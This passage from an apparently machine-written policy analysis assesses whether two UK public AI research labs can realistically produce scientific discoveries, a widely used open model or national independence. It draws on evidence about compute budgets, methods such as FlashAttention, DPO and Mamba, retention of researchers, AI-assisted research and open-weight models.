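Compute requirements are rising as well. Barnett found that they grew about 2.5-fold a year among methods that needed a significant amount of compute. If that continues, a typical method of this kind in 2028 will need 10²⁴ operations, or roughly 700,000 GPU hours. A lab with 2 million GPU hours a year could run fewer than three such projects annually. Barnett also expects a typical method to need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s by then, so the number of chips the labs can use at once will matter.

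### Which university methods did companies adopt?

FlashAttention is the clearest success. A graphics processor has a small amount of fast memory and a much larger amount of slower memory. Standard attention software wrote the score for every pair of tokens to the slow memory and read it back. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoided this by processing the text in blocks small enough for the fast memory.

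The difficulty was that attention turns its scores into shares that add up to 1, which seems to require all the scores at once. FlashAttention instead keeps the highest score so far, m, and a running total, ℓ, of exp(score − m). It combines two blocks with the formula

ℓ = exp(m₁ − m)ℓ₁ + exp(m₂ − m)ℓ₂

where m is the larger of m₁ and m₂. Suppose one block has scores of 1 and 3 and the next has scores of 2 and 5. Their separate totals are 1.135 and 1.050, and the formula combines them into 1.203. A program that had all four scores at once would get the same total.

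In a test with a medium-sized version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic than the standard software. But it moved 4.4 GB of data instead of 40.3 GB and took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. Earlier researchers had mostly tried to reduce the arithmetic by approximating attention. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, the FlashAttention family makes exact attention about as fast as the approximations. Dao and colleagues published their code, and engineers at Meta and NVIDIA have since built on the method.

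Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Stanford researchers introduced in 2023, simplified the training that makes a model's answers more helpful. Developers had usually trained a second model to score answers, then used reinforcement learning to raise the first model's scores. DPO learns directly from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. For each pair, it reduces the error

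−log s(β[log(p₊/q₊) − log(p₋/q₋)])

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities the model gives to the preferred and rejected answers, and q₊ and q₋ are the probabilities it gave before this training. The function s converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Training therefore makes the preferred answer relatively more likely. The researchers used models with no more than about 6 billion weights. Meta later used DPO for Llama 3, and OpenAI offered it to customers who wanted to adapt its models.

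Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Princeton introduced Mamba, a state-space model, in 2023. Their largest model had 2.8 billion weights. NVIDIA, IBM and the Israeli company AI21 Labs have since released models that combine Mamba layers with attention. But Mamba has not replaced the transformer, and the makers of the best closed models don't say whether they use it.

The methods that were easiest to adopt changed the least about how companies build models. FlashAttention gives the same answers as ordinary attention apart from rounding, so a company could check it in an afternoon and use it in its next training run. DPO works on an already trained model. To adopt Mamba, a company has to train a new model and risk an expensive failure. SOFAIR's new architectures will face the same obstacle, as will BOLD's alternatives to backpropagation if the lab wants companies to train models from scratch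 with them. It would be easier to persuade companies to use BOLD's methods to improve existing models.

### Do small experiments predict large ones?

An idea can look better or worse in a small experiment than it turns out to be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the transformer's advantage over the models it replaced grew as researchers used more compute.

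Researchers wanted to explain an earlier estimate that better methods had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. First, they removed newer features from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Then they trained transformers and LSTMs, the leading type of language model before 2017, at a range of sizes and compared how quickly each improved.

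In the small experiments, all the changes together made training 7.9 times more efficient than with an LSTM. Multiplying their separate effects would have given a 21.7-fold gain, so the improvements partly overlapped. Most of the individual changes saved less than half the compute, and that share changed little as the models grew.

By contrast, the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers grew with the accuracy required. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest accuracy, but 29 times to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to a typical large training run of 2023, the researchers estimated that an LSTM would need 352 times as much compute as even an early transformer. They estimated that all the methods they considered together improved efficiency 3,360 times by 2023. The transformer and a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training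 data account for 88% of that gain, if each doubling of efficiency counts equally.

The larger figures are much less certain than the smaller ones. The biggest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights. The researchers had to extend their curves a very long way to reach 2023, so a small error in a curve's slope would change the result a lot. They didn't test better training data, and an LSTM might have done better with more careful tuning.

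If the finding holds, a small lab could discard an excellent idea because it looks mediocre in small experiments. The two UK labs should be able to avoid the worst of this problem. The 2023 run in the study would have taken about 1.3 × 10²² operations, or 9,000 GPU hours, so BOLD's initial allocation could cover more than 300 runs of that size. That is still far less computing than the leading companies use now. So the labs could test each promising method at several sizes and publish how quickly it improves as it is scaled up, even when it loses to the standard method at every size they can run. Someone with a larger computer could then decide whether to take it further.

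A related objection comes from "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises it as claiming that simple methods that can use more compute have produced more breakthroughs than knowledge designed into a system by hand. This counts against some kinds of new method, but it may even favour evolution strategies, which are simple and easy to spread across many chips. The objection is stronger if SOFAIR tries to copy particular features of the human brain.

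### Can the labs keep their ideas and their people?

The labs plan to publish their work, so companies will be able to use it immediately. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026), two Meta engineers and a colleague at Colfax Research improved on FlashAttention-4, the latest version, with software that was 7.3% faster on average across 24 tests on NVIDIA's newer chips. They also published their techniques, so universities can learn from them. But companies don't have to publish, and a company would be more tempted to keep an improvement secret if it gave a large advantage.

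Any lead is also likely to be short. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a method that halved the compute would equal less than eight months of ordinary progress, and a tenfold saving would equal about two years. A new method can still add to everyone else's improvements, but a lab can't expect one discovery to keep it ahead for the length of the award.

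Pay is another problem. Every three days, OpenAI gives its staff shares worth more than the whole UK award, while a BOLD Fellow can earn at most £84,663 a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the number of staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. These estimates suggest strong demand for the kind of people the labs want to hire, but they don't show how many are leaving British universities.

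A researcher who takes a company job can still contribute to public research. Tri Dao, who led the work on FlashAttention as a Stanford student and co-invented Mamba, went on to hold both a professorship at Princeton and a senior post at the start-up Together AI, and has kept publishing. For the labs, this arrangement would be far better than a resignation, provided the person still has time to supervise students.

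### Does AI help the companies more than the labs?

Leading companies now use AI to speed up their own research. Cunningham and colleagues collected several measures of this. In one survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic reported a figure of about four times for one of its models. Both figures rely on people's own estimates, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the trend is clearly upward. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

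The companies would have an enormous advantage if this process became self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues measured AI's ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. By their rough calculation, making training methods 15% more efficient improves a model by about one point. If that extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive, each gain leads to another at least as large. They estimated that the real effect had been about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a one-point gain would lead to about 0.6 of a point more, and the gains would fade without more people or chips. But the effect had been growing, and in September they did not rule out reaching 15% soon.

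An AI agent improved on published research in an NVIDIA experiment. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave the agent the code for FlashAttention-4, technical manuals and a way of testing its work, then left it to run unaided for seven days. It tried more than 500 ideas and produced 40 versions of its software. The final version was up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, which had taken experts months to optimise.

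The companies' AI advantage should worry university groups that specialise in making existing calculations faster. A computer can check within minutes whether such software is correct and how fast it runs, so an AI agent can make thousands of attempts. Checking a new architecture takes far longer because it means training models with it, so Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help less there. The companies' advantage may therefore be smaller in the area where BOLD and SOFAIR work, although it could grow.

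The labs can use AI agents too. NVIDIA's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic sold to the public. The agent also wrote software for Gated DeltaNet, the fixed-size memory used in Olmo Hybrid, that was up to 4.1 times as fast as an established version. If an agent can write fast software for an unusual architecture in days, a small lab could test its ideas much more fairly than it could a few years ago. However, the companies will often have better models than the ones they sell, and far more chips to run them on.

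### What have public projects abroad produced?

Switzerland has already built a national model, Apertus, which came out in 2025. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a public consortium trained it on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. The larger version has 70 billion weights, and the consortium trained it on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, that takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 4.4 million GPU hours. BOLD's entire allocation for its first 18 months would cover two-thirds of those hours.

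Apertus shows that a public project can train a large model and be completely open about how it did so. The model did not match the best open-weight models of its time, most of which came from companies. A UK lab that tried to repeat the project would use more than two years of computing time and probably also fall short of the best open-weight models.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which makes the Olmo models, is closer to what SOFAIR wants to be. In 2025, the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA announced $152 million over five years for Ai2's open models, or about £113 million at the rate used above. That is nearly twice the maximum UK award, and it went to one organisation that already had experienced staff. Ai2 publishes its data and code as well as its weights, which let the Olmo Hybrid team make such a careful comparison. Ai2's influence on other researchers may matter more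 than how many people use its models.

Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that experiments for Olmo 3 used roughly nine times as much compute as final training runs, a split similar to OpenAI's. Training the 7-billion-weight version would take about 180,000 GPU hours. If SOFAIR needed the same proportion of experiments for a model of that size, the total would be about 1.8 million hours, nearly all of the 2 million a lab can expect in a year. Much of the experimental work would be research the lab wanted to do anyway, but a lab that plans only for the final run will run out of computer time.

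Germany's federal agency for disruptive innovation, SPRIND, relies more on competition. In its challenges, it typically funds several teams at once and drops some after each stage. EPSRC started with only two labs, though it can also stop funding a lab at its stage gate. SPRIND's approach gives more outsiders a chance, but it spreads the early money more thinly and makes it harder for a team to plan long-term research.

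### How far behind are open models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. For each open model, Raschka found the date when a closed model first matched its score on a combined index of tests.

| Model | Weights | Developer | Score | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
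| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | Anthropic (US) | 368 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | Moonshot AI (China) | 337 | 93 |
| Ergo | Open | Amazon (US) | 323 | 177 |

In September, Mozilla estimated the gap at about four months. Both measures may understate it, because companies often have better, unreleased models.

Businesses now use open models for serious work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote that models such as Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's products so successful. Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice as many as OpenAI's service for software developers had in March.

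Open weights can also help a developer that is short of chips. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it launched Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets other organisations run the model for some users, and SOFAIR could reach many users the same way without paying to serve them.

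SOFAIR would still have to train a model worth downloading. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). At 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, about 90 times the memory of a 16 GB laptop. SOFAIR can't compete at that size, but a model that large is too big for home computers, so it wouldn't compete with SOFAIR's models there.

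### Which aims are realistic?

*A scientific discovery* is the most realistic of the three. University teams with a few chips have developed methods that changed how companies train AI, and the UK labs will have far more compute than those teams did. But nobody knows how many similar attempts failed, which is the main reason for doubt. The best evidence of success would be another organisation using a lab's method in a model it depends on. Papers and prizes would be weaker evidence, because a method can influence academics without being good enough for anyone to use.

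*A widely used open model* is a harder target. Companies release stronger open models every few months, so SOFAIR's would soon be outdated even if it started out ahead. The lab has a better chance if it offers something the companies don't. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Hospitals, regulators and researchers who need to know what went into a model might accept a somewhat weaker one if it came with that information. Software like FlashAttention could also reach far more people than a model, since it doesn't go out of date each time someone releases a better model.

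*National independence* is the least realistic, because foreign companies can use the labs' discoveries as soon as they appear. Gundlach and colleagues argue that organisations with the most compute have gained the most from new methods. If BOLD found another method whose advantage grew with scale, the discovery could be historic and still leave the UK further behind the leading companies. Methods that save compute at every scale would be better for independence, even if they were less impressive, because a British university or start-up could benefit as much as a company with a hundred times as many chips.
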